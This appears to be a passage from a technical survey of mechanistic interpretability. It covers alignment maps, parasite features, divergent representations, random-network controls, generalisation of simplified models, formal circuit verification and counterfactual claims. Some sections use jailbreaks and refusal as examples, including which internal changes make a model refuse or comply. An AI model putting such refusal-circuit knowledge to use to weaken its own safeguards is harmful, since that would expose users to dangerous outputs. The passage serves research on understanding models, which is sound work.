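The groups lie at least δ_disc on either side of zero along the discriminative direction, and "spread" is the largest difference within a group. A state reliably produces one output or the other once it is more than δ_steer from zero along the steering direction. "Max" is the largest distance from zero that ordinary states reach in that direction, and "gap" is the smallest distance between an ordinary state and the threshold. A suitable k exists when

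gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc)

Nothing in this condition requires the model to use the two directions together. A similar theorem with stricter conditions holds for rotations.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotated the state and then applied a linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, such maps made the subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, they appeared to find the carried 1 in two-digit addition, which rotations had failed to find in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

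To examine the carry result, the researchers moved the model's state to many points in the plane formed by the two coordinates. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal instead. By contrast, when they looked for the grammatical number of a subject, which the model does use to choose a verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

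They also removed the whole plane from the model's state. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes. If the model relied on this plane for its carry, many more answers should have been wrong. Backup components could have hidden some of the damage, so this result alone isn't conclusive. But the researchers could also use the separation between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to explain if they had found the model's own carry variable.

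The two parasite features would mislead us about different queries. The gender algorithm is wrong about ordinary outputs, because the model uses a singular verb after "the woman". A simple input-output test exposes this error. The carry algorithm gives the right answers to ordinary sums and correctly predicts the results of many swaps, but it is wrong about the effect of an ablation. It is also wrong about the local query of which information the model's later steps use to compute the tens digit.

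Researchers disagree about when such a map is misleading. Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion, in which a map combines a direction that has no effect on the output with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so an explanation that uses such a direction isn't necessarily false. *Parasite Features* relies instead on the two directions being causally independent, which it doesn't formally define. It proposes two signs of independence: the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, or moving along one doesn't affect how the other changes the output.

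### When new coordinates keep their meaning

If linearity doesn't guarantee a faithful map, we need another way to tell harmless recodings from harmful ones. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* for concepts that occupy blocks of several coordinates. They assume a correct explanation in which each concept corresponds to one block, and ask which changes to the coordinates are certain to preserve this correspondence, whatever the concepts are.

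We can recode each block in any invertible way, linear or not, and then rearrange the coordinates without breaking any possible explanation built on the blocks, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one such explanation, though it may preserve a particular one.

Their counterexample is the recoding that made E5 fit. Replace two bits x1 and x2 with

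y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2

Setting x1 to 0 is an ordinary intervention in the old coordinates, but in the new ones it copies the current value of y2 into y1 instead of setting a variable to a fixed value. Computing x1 also requires both y1 and y2, so the two concepts no longer have separate blocks. Mixing blocks can cause these problems even when the map is linear, and a nonlinear map that stays within a block is harmless.

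In a small experiment, Zaghw and colleagues trained eleven autoencoders (networks that compress data and then reconstruct it) on artificial data with two known concepts. Five reconstructed the data well enough to use. The researchers changed a concept in one of the five and transferred the change to the other four by translating whole blocks. The results had a normalised squared error of at most 0.012, compared with 0.007 to 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

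This helps only if we already know the blocks. The theorem assumes them, along with a correct explanation, but DAS is used to find both. The experiment also used data that matched the autoencoders' design and had labels for the concepts. For someone with a trained language model and an uncertain explanation, the theorem gives a restriction that a trustworthy map must satisfy, but no method for finding such a map.

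### States the network never reaches

A map can also mislead us by putting the network into a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues call such states divergent representations in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), and show how easily they arise. Suppose a group's natural states fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both of which lie on the circle's edge, we get (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The same can happen with nearly every shape, the exception being a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

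They found divergence with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and using a version of DAS to swap states. In each case, the altered states differed more from natural states than natural states differed from each other.

The change in state can be harmless, for example if the next layer ignores the direction in which the state moved, or if a later component uses only the sign of a value whose size is unusual. In other cases, the new state activates a part of the network that normally does nothing.

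Grant and colleagues give a small example in which a neuron computes x1 + x2 − x3 − x4 and outputs 0 if the result is negative. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The neuron outputs 0 on all four. To turn a B into an A, we add the average difference between the classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the neuron now outputs 0.5. The network classifies this state as A, as intended, but only because of a neuron that has no influence on any natural A.

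They extend the example to show that an intervention can seem safe in one context but not in another. The altered state still leads to class A in some contexts, but in others it leads to a third class, C, which those contexts would not naturally produce.

In all these cases, the test correctly answers a query about the intervention performed. The mistake is to treat this as an answer to a local query about how the network normally works, or to an interventional query about untested contexts.

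The proposed remedy adds a penalty when training the map. For each swap, we average natural states that have the variable values the swapped state should have, and penalise the map if the swapped state is far from this average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty of this kind reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, a version of the penalty reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and raised IIA from 99.7% to 99.9%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

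This penalty would apply to the map in the theorem's proof, which sends swapped states to places the network doesn't normally reach. It would not apply to the recoding for E5, where every swap leads to whichever of the four natural states has the right values of a and d. Parasite features can also go unpenalized, because the state after a swap may be one the model often reaches from other inputs.

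### Several explanations with the same score

E3 and E5 both score 100% on the toy network, E3 with the obvious map and E5 with the recoding, but they conflict on whether the output depends on h4. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of conflict in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that they exhaustively searched small networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when the networks were random. Many incompatible circuits remained after they kept only those that were both faithful and minimal. They also found that one algorithm could match several different parts of the same network.

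A general preference for simple explanations can't always tell us which one to choose. In the toy network, h1 and h2 play identical roles, and the circuit of h1 and h3 is as small and as faithful as the circuit of h2 and h3.

Adding more varied queries to a test can reduce the number of explanations that answer every query correctly, and can never increase it. Setting h4 directly, without the recoding, eliminates E5. On the input (1,1), setting only h1 to 0 shows that the circuit of h1 and h3 is incomplete, and setting only h2 to 0 shows the same for the circuit of h2 and h3. Explanations that pass the same test agree on every query in it but may disagree on any other, including local queries. Even if only one explanation passes, it may be false, since the only map that fits a proposed algorithm could still be a parasite.

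### Comparison with untrained networks

A basic check is to run the same method on a network that can't contain the mechanism. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study where researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations. A standard analysis of its brain scans made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and so found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

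For neural networks, the paper proposes scoring B copies of the network with random weights. If r of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

p = (1 + r) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With the most flexible maps, every random Pythia model scores 100% on the indirect-object task, so p is 1 however well the trained model does.

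The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than random guessing at every layer. Compared with probes on 100 random versions of BERT, however, the result was not statistically significant at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random versions only in the middle layers. A probe's success in the other layers is therefore not evidence of anything the model learned to compute. Those layers may still contain the information, because much of it is available from the words themselves.

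Random networks are a weaker check against parasite features. Training may create both a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and a direction that changes the answer by 10, even if the model never connects them. A random network may have neither direction, so a parasite feature built from them would pass the comparison. A nonsense algorithm is a better control here. If the same kind of map can also make the subject's gender control the verb, or make the carry change the answer by some amount other than 10, a high score for the real hypothesis is weak evidence that the model uses it.

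## Does an explanation that fits the tested inputs predict behaviour on new ones?

The toy network has only four inputs, so we could test every explanation on all of them. Nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers test an explanation on a sample of inputs and hope it also holds for others.

We can use ordinary statistics to judge how far to trust the explanation on new inputs from the same source as the sample. If it matches the network's output on all 3,000 randomly drawn inputs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one in a thousand inputs from that source. But if the source contains no long sentences, this test doesn't show whether the explanation works on them. Inputs of a kind missing from the source are called out-of-distribution. Queries about the network's output on them are still input-output queries, but they need their own class because an explanation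 can answer all the ordinary ones correctly and get these wrong.

An explanation may fail on new inputs because two features always occur together in the data, as with the coloured digits. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from translation. If every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that activates for all of them may detect either doctors or men. Only a neuron that detects doctors would suggest that the model chooses a grammatical gender based on someone's profession.

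### Simplified models that stop matching

Researchers often explain a component by simplifying it and studying the simplified version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simplified transformers still match the originals on new kinds of input.

The main task used strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model had to find the most recent opening bracket that was still unmatched. After "([]{", for example, the only possible closing bracket is "}". The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at every position, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket. The model was almost perfect on unseen bracket patterns and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting than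 in training.

The researchers tried three simplifications of the second attention head. The first reduced its queries and keys from 32 dimensions to the few along which they vary most. The second replaced each query and key with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. The third made the head put all its attention on the single best match. The researchers fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings.

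With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns it often differed, although the original was still nearly always right. Clustering led to similar errors. Someone who relied on these simplified models would have underestimated the original's accuracy on unfamiliar patterns. The third method matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. At these depths the original sometimes gives most of its attention to the right bracket but too much to others, and the simplification removes that flaw.

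The reduced models tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the right one, which suggests that they had lost information about the exact depth but kept whether it was odd or even. Whether the depth is odd or even is a more prominent feature of the queries and keys than the exact depth. This loss can go unnoticed if the test strings are too shallow. For example, suppose a head stores depth as two numbers, a large one that is positive at odd depths and negative at even depths, and a small one that grows with depth. If all the test strings have depth 1 or 2, the large number alone identifies the depth, and dropping the small one changes nothing. At depth 3, the simplified head can't distinguish 3 from 1.

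New kinds of input explain less of this gap than they seem to. The test strings with familiar patterns were unusually short, at most 30 symbols. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new patterns, and the simplified models did about as badly on them as on long strings with unfamiliar patterns. A random sample from the training distribution would therefore have revealed this failure, but not the failures on deeper nesting, because that distribution contains no strings nested that deeply.

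A second experiment used larger models that predicted the next character of Java code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and looked only at characters that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified models agreed with the original consistently less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seems to perform induction, copying names from earlier in the code. When this head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap. In a third task, models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, and a gap appeared for longer outputs but not for new combinations with a familiar verb.

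A simplification doesn't always fail on new inputs, but we can't tell whether it will from its agreement with the original model on familiar ones. Fitting it to more varied data might help, but it could still leave out a feature that matters for unusual inputs if that feature accounts for too little of the variation in the data. All these models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might make the simplified model differ more from the original on new inputs.

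### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Other researchers have had some success in using a model's internals to predict its behaviour on new inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. They used five tasks:

- picking the name that occurs only once in a sentence, as in the indirect-object task
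- judging whether a price lies between two others
- naming the country of a city
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter.

For each task, they changed the questions in two ways that kept the same rule for a correct answer but made the model less accurate. For instance, they replaced common American names with Chinese ones, or added typos.

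Their more successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions:

1. On questions the model answers correctly, use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the part of the internal state that holds a variable from a proposed algorithm.
2. Run the model on a new question and record that part.
3. Swap it into the model's runs on several questions that it is known to answer correctly.
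4. Predict that the new answer is right if these runs usually give the output that the algorithm predicts.

In the name task, the variable is whether the unrepeated name came first or second. Suppose it came first in the new sentence. We swap the state recorded from that sentence into another one, which mentions Anna and Tom and then repeats Anna. The model would normally answer "Tom" there, but after the swap it should answer "Anna", the first name. If it doesn't, the model probably failed to work out the position in the new sentence, and its answer to that sentence is suspect.

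The second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the same part of the state. If the classifier's confidence is low, the method predicts that the network will answer incorrectly.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe to recognise right and wrong answers from the model's state at the end of the question, without testing what that state does. The table shows results for one change per task. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

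| Change to the questions | Model's own confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the question | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Example cities all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| A misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Longer Harry Potter passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

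Counterfactual simulation was best for eight of the ten changes, and on average it scored about 14% higher than earlier methods. Value probing was usually worse. Tests on familiar data can also mislead. The probe at the end of the question scored 0.96 on ordinary price questions, better than counterfactual simulation, but only 0.63 when the currency symbol alone was changed. A probe's score also depends on which part of the state it reads. For Chinese names, a probe on the part that holds the variable scored 0.81, while one on the remaining parts scored 0.54.

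Higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally went with better predictions on familiar data, but this relationship disappeared once IIA was close to 100%. Some parts of the state in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Two explanations with equal IIA can therefore differ in how well they predict behaviour, and the researchers suggest using prediction as an additional test.

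These results address a narrower question than the one a simplified model is meant to answer. Counterfactual simulation predicts whether the model's answer is right, but not which wrong answer it will give. It also requires the model's internal state on the new question, so we have to run the model first. We can therefore use it to flag doubtful answers, but not to learn in advance which kinds of question the model will get wrong.

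### A clue that predicts the rule without producing it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made predictions about models' behaviour on new inputs by looking only at what happens inside the models on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. A model could accept strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or strings that are properly nested. The rules disagree on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, and the training data included no such strings.

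All the models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they differed widely on the new ones. Of the 270 models, 66 accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They can't have followed that rule on familiar strings, because it would have given the wrong answer for about half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the models learned to suppress it only where it caused errors. If so, even a perfect account of these models' outputs on familiar strings would be wrong about the new ones.

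To predict the rule, the researchers looked for attention heads that track nesting. The string "())(" breaks the nesting rule at its third symbol, where closing parentheses outnumber the opening ones so far. A head tracks nesting if its attention at the end of the string separates all such positions from the rest. Among the models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head on familiar strings rejected most of the new strings. About a third of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head on familiar ones.

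When similar models were available for comparison, knowing the training set-up, such as the number of layers, predicted the rule better than the attention heads did (0.95 against 0.85, on the same scale as the table above). For a training set-up with no earlier examples, that knowledge was close to useless at 0.54, while the attention heads still scored 0.73.

The researchers tested whether these heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing all the attention heads in a model to spread their attention evenly. Models with heads that always attend to the positions that break the rule became worse at rejecting the new strings, but models with heads that switch between the two kinds of position depending on how the string ends became better at it. So although heads of the second type are a sign that a model follows the nesting rule, they seem to hinder it from doing so.

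This result depends on how the researchers sorted the heads. They sorted them by their behaviour on the new strings, where a quarter of the switching heads had changed their behaviour. When they instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is what the predictions used, removing either type tended to make the models worse. The evidence that a predictive head works against the rule therefore comes from heads that one can identify only by testing them on the new strings.

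The researchers also studied a simpler case, using 79 models that turn statements into questions. In training, a model could succeed by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front. With "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Models with a head that attended to the main verb on familiar sentences usually followed the second rule on new ones. Removing those heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Nothing suggests that the models depend on these heads, but they may still use them, because other parts may have compensated for the removal, as h2 does for h1 in the toy network.

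The explanation "this head makes the model follow the second rule" would then give correct answers to many out-of-distribution queries and still be wrong about the mechanism. Similarly, Li and colleagues mention that red hair is associated with a different response to painkillers, but we don't expect dyeing someone's hair to change their response. Correct predictions on new inputs are evidence that the explanation has identified something informative. Whether it produces the behaviour is an interventional query, which requires an intervention to answer.

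A researcher might also make the reverse mistake, deciding that these heads hardly matter after ablating them only on familiar strings. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, but it changed behaviour on the new strings substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

These findings are compatible with the advantage Huang and colleagues found for causal features. Huang and colleagues asked on which inputs one model would be right, whereas Li and colleagues asked which of many models would follow a given rule. The second question requires a population of comparable models, and such populations are rare. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit analyses study a single model, often at a single point in its training. Li and colleagues present their result as proof that prediction and mechanism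 can split, and make no claim about how common this is.

### Proving agreement over a whole region

We can sometimes prove, rather than predict, that a circuit will match the network on new inputs close to the tested ones. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits that provably match the network throughout a continuous region of inputs. They define two guarantees. Let f_G be the whole network, f_C the circuit, and δ the largest difference between them that we will tolerate.

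A circuit is input-robust if, with everything outside it fixed at chosen values α,

|f_C(z, rest = α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in a region Z

The region might contain every image we can make by changing each pixel of a test image by at most a small amount. There are infinitely many such images, so no sample could cover them all.

A circuit is patching-robust if, for each test input x,

|f_C(x, rest = α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the rest can take on inputs in Z

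This condition holds the input fixed and covers the whole range of ablation values, whereas ordinary faithfulness scores use one value or a sample of them.

To prove the first guarantee, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then checks whether any input in the region makes the outputs of the two halves differ by more than δ. For the second guarantee, the circuit receives the test input x, while the whole network receives any input z from the region. The activations that z produces outside the circuit are then used as the ablation in the circuit's copy.

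To see how such a proof works, suppose a network computes max(u, v), where u and v are both copies of the input x. The circuit keeps only u and sets v to 0. For x between 1 and 2, the network and the circuit both output x, but the verifier still has to prove that they agree. It can easily compute that each output lies between 1 and 2, but this only proves that they differ by at most 1, which isn't enough if δ is 0.1. If the verifier splits the region into ten equal pieces, both outputs lie within the same interval of width 0.1 on each piece, so they never differ by more than 0.1. Real verifiers compute tighter bounds than these, but they also split regions when the first attempt is inconclusive.

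The same circuit fails the second test. If x is 1 and v takes its value from the input 2, the circuit outputs 2 while the network outputs 1. As in explanation E2, the circuit leaves out a duplicate, here v, but the values are numbers instead of bits. Other circuits pass only the second test. Suppose a network computes u + c, and c is 5 on every input. A circuit that leaves out c still matches the network when c takes its value from another input, because that value is also 5. When c is set to 0, the circuit's output is always 5 too low.

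Input-robustness covers new inputs under one fixed ablation, while patching-robustness covers the tested inputs under many ablations, so neither guarantee implies the other.

The experiments used four small image networks. For each, the researchers built about a hundred circuits, most of them based on three images of one class. They started from the whole network and removed components one at a time, keeping each removal if the circuit still passed a check. The check was a proof for the certified circuits and a comparison on the three images themselves for the others. The table shows how many of the uncertified circuits held over the full region or range.

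| Network's task | Hold for all inputs in the region | Hold for all ablations, if found with zeros | Hold for all ablations, if found with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Certified circuits hold 100% of the time because of how the search works. It is more informative that the uncertified circuits often fail, even though their test images lie at the centre of the region. Certification made the circuits only a little larger. For CIFAR-10, the input-robust circuits averaged 19 of the network's 72 filters, compared with 16 for the uncertified ones. The main drawback was time, at about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second. In the ablation experiment, the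 CIFAR-10 circuits kept about 65 of the 72 filters regardless of method, so they hardly simplify the network.

Hadad and colleagues can also require both guarantees at once. Under some conditions on the two regions, a circuit that passes will still pass after components are added. Faithfulness scores usually lack this property, so a search that removes one component at a time can get stuck. Suppose an output is p XOR q XOR r, where q and r are identical and cancel out. Removing either one alone changes the output, so the search keeps both, although it could have removed the pair. With the combined guarantee, under the same conditions, the search always ends with a circuit that would fail if any component or group of components were removed.

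In the classification tasks, the proofs bound only the score for the correct class, so the circuit may still give another class a higher score than the network does and classify an image differently. The largest network had 72 components to choose from, and verification gets hard so quickly as networks grow that nobody can yet verify a circuit this way in a large language model. The proofs also cover only small regions, whose infinitely many images are all slight alterations of images the researchers already had. The failures that Friedman and colleagues found were on deeper nesting and other programming languages, which are larger changes than these.

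## Can a counterfactual claim about one prompt be checked?

Faithfulness scores and proofs over a region cover many runs at once, but a counterfactual claim can be about a single run. For example, after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) has led a model to give somebody dangerous instructions, people want to know what would have had to be different inside the model for it to refuse. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) argues that such claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, such as data in which one property changes while others stay the same. The paper uses refusal to illustrate all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy.

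| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses? | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | If we replace the layer's state with a chosen one, does the model refuse more often? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
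| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | This change would have made the model refuse on this run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual question has three steps. Abduction infers the hidden facts behind what happened, action makes the change, and prediction works out the result with those hidden facts held fixed. Joshi and colleagues apply it to a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", asking what the model would have answered if layer 5 had been in the state it reaches on "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching performs only the action step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. In their view, most counterfactual claims in interpretability are interventional claims worded as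 counterfactuals.

### Running the same prompt again

Abduction is difficult with a patient because the answer may depend on unrecorded facts, whereas in a network the prompt and the weights determine everything else. Mueller, Joshi's co-author, wrote in 2024 that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers control the whole computation.

We answer the Eiffel Tower question by running the prompt again, putting the Colosseum state into layer 5 and letting the later layers compute. We must specify which positions in the text receive the new state, since the two prompts may differ in length. The network's own equations are the structural model, and no hidden facts remain to infer. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when activation patching in transformers gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

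A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so to check what it would have done on a particular run, we also need to keep the random numbers from that run. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model refuses with probability 0.6. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model refuses if the number is below 0.6. The number is 0.7, so the model complies. We then change a component, which raises the probability of refusal to 0.8. If we reuse the 0.7 from the original run, the model refuses, because 0.7 is below 0.8.

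| What we know about the original draw | Probability that the model would have refused |
|---|---|
| The number was 0.7 | 1 |
| The model complied, but nobody saved the number | 0.5 |
| Nothing, so we draw a new number | 0.8 |

In the second row, the number must have been between 0.6 and 1, and half of that range is below 0.8. This is a real case of abduction, needed only because nobody saved the number. The third row answers an interventional query, even though it concerns a single prompt.

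Joshi and colleagues also give an example from safety, where we might ask whether an output would have been harmful if we had not intervened. For a single reply, we can check this by switching the intervention off and rerunning the prompt with the same random numbers. Checking is harder if the model has been exchanging emails with people, because we can't rerun their replies.

### What stays the same

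Joshi and colleagues are right that a counterfactual must specify what we hold fixed. An ordinary intervention on a component holds everything before that component fixed. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, instead changes the input until a neuron's activation falls, then runs the unchanged network on the new input, because setting the neuron to zero can produce a state that no input produces.

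The two conventions can give different answers. On the toy network's input (1,1), forcing h1 to 0 leaves the output at 1, because h2 is still 1. If we change the input to make h1 equal to 0, h2 becomes 0 as well, and so does the output.

Moving the input to suppress a neuron shows how a run with that neuron less active would differ as a whole, but not what the neuron itself affects. Bleher's results illustrate this in a small network built by hand to classify points by quadrant. First-layer neurons detected the signs of the two coordinates, and a later neuron detected the quadrant. Moving the input to suppress the later neuron also changed the earlier ones, although its output does not feed into them.

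### Activations, concepts and untried interventions

Once we have settled these details, we can check a counterfactual about a named activation by making the change and running the model. For the jailbroken prompt, we can check whether the model refuses after any proposed change. Many changes will probably work. For example, replacing the state just before the output with the state from a refused prompt should usually cause a refusal, but this tells us almost nothing about how the model decides to refuse. A successful run shows that the change would have caused a refusal, but not that it is the only such change or that it resembles the model's normal mechanism.

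A claim about a concept is harder to check. Suppose a model declines to describe a chemistry experiment, and someone says it would have complied if it hadn't believed the user was a child. Because no part of the network is labeled "believes the user is a child", we need an alignment map that specifies which states represent this belief and which state to replace them with.

The answer to a counterfactual question can depend on which map we use. For example, if we ask what the toy network would have output on (1,1) had a XOR b been 1, the answer is 1 if we set h4 directly and 0 if we use E5's recoding. We can compute both exactly, but the question doesn't specify which one we want.

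Supervision helps here. To find the belief about age, we might collect pairs of prompts in which only the user's age differs. But if every child in our data also writes short sentences, the map may pick out short sentences instead. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example with sentiment and topic. They describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, it provably recovers them, apart from their order and scale. They add that an intervention is still needed to show that the model computes with these concepts.

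People also want explanations to predict the results of interventions that nobody has run. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual as a question about an unobserved intervention, so a question stops being counterfactual once we run the intervention. Part of this dispute is therefore about what "counterfactual" means. Under any definition, we can check any one prediction, but even a single prompt allows too many combinations of changes to check them all.

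### Redundant components

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim. A set of components S is necessary for the output on an input x₀ if

y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀)

that is, if setting S to 0 would have changed the output. In the toy network we can work this out directly.

| Change | Output on (1,1) | Output on (0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| h1 set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 set to 0 | 1 | 0 |
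| h1 and h2 set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h1 set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

On (1,1), neither h1 nor h2 is necessary on its own, but at least one of them is needed. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, yet it would be strange to conclude that neither rock broke it.

A search that removes one component at a time would miss h1 on all four inputs, but setting h1 to 1 on (0,1) changes the output from 0 to 1. Mueller therefore recommends both removing active components and activating inactive ones.

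In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this advice to classify connections. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, the contributions add up. Removing inputs one at a time from a normal run reveals AND and ADDER gates, while restoring them one at a time in a corrupted run reveals OR and ADDER gates. A connection that appears only when we restore it therefore belongs to an OR gate. Their analysis of language models suggests that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, and that AND gates often link different functions that are all necessary.

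The rule assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, so it can miss a gate even in the toy network. If the corrupted input is (0,1), restoring h1 or h2 changes the output to 1, and we find the OR gate. If it is (0,0), h3 is also 0, so restoring h1 or h2 alone does nothing, because the OR gate's result has to pass through an AND with h3. The rule can also misclassify some ADDER gates as OR gates if the two searches use different thresholds for what counts as an effect.

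Language models contain backups, though they don't all work like h2. Mueller describes the backup name movers in GPT-2 as a case of preemption, in which one cause suppresses the effect of another while both are present. In 2024, he wrote that nobody had shown backups that act simultaneously in a large language model. The effects of components with the same job usually add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference.

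Removing one component at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model placed a backup above a non-backup head only 60% of the time. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main name movers were removed did so 94% of the time.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) followed the process more gradually in Pythia-410M by removing ten information-retrieving heads one at a time. The net response from backups grew as more heads were removed. Such a response can come from a spare component that switches on, but it can also come from the standing opposition that Ahmad and colleagues describe, which they also found in seven heads on the indirect-object task.

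We can correctly answer a counterfactual query about one head by running the model with that head removed. This doesn't show whether the model could still do the task without the information the head carries. To test that, we have to remove every component that carries the information, and we may not know them all.

Testing groups of neurons can also mislead us. Bleher suppressed groups in small trained classifiers and found cases where suppressing four neurons together changed a fifth neuron. Some untrained networks also contained groups of four with this kind of effect, so finding one is not evidence that training created it.

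### Effects that cancel

A correct answer about the average can be wrong about every prompt. Suppose we test a component on two harmful requests:

| | Normal run | Component removed |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | Refuses | Complies |
| Request 2 | Complies | Refuses |

The model refuses half the time in both columns, so the average effect of removing the component is zero. An explanation in which the component has no effect on refusal predicts this average correctly but is wrong about both requests. Someone who trusted that explanation and removed the component would make the model comply with request 1.

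We can calculate how much an average might hide. If the model refuses a share p of the requests normally and a share q after the change, the share of requests on which its behaviour changed is

at least |p − q| and at most min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

When p and q are both 0.5, this share can be anything from 0 to 1. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, it is between 0.1 and 0.3, so it may be up to three times the drop of 0.1. With a network, we can run every request both ways and count the changes, and the variation Miller and colleagues found between prompts is a good reason to do so.

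### Models built to answer counterfactual questions

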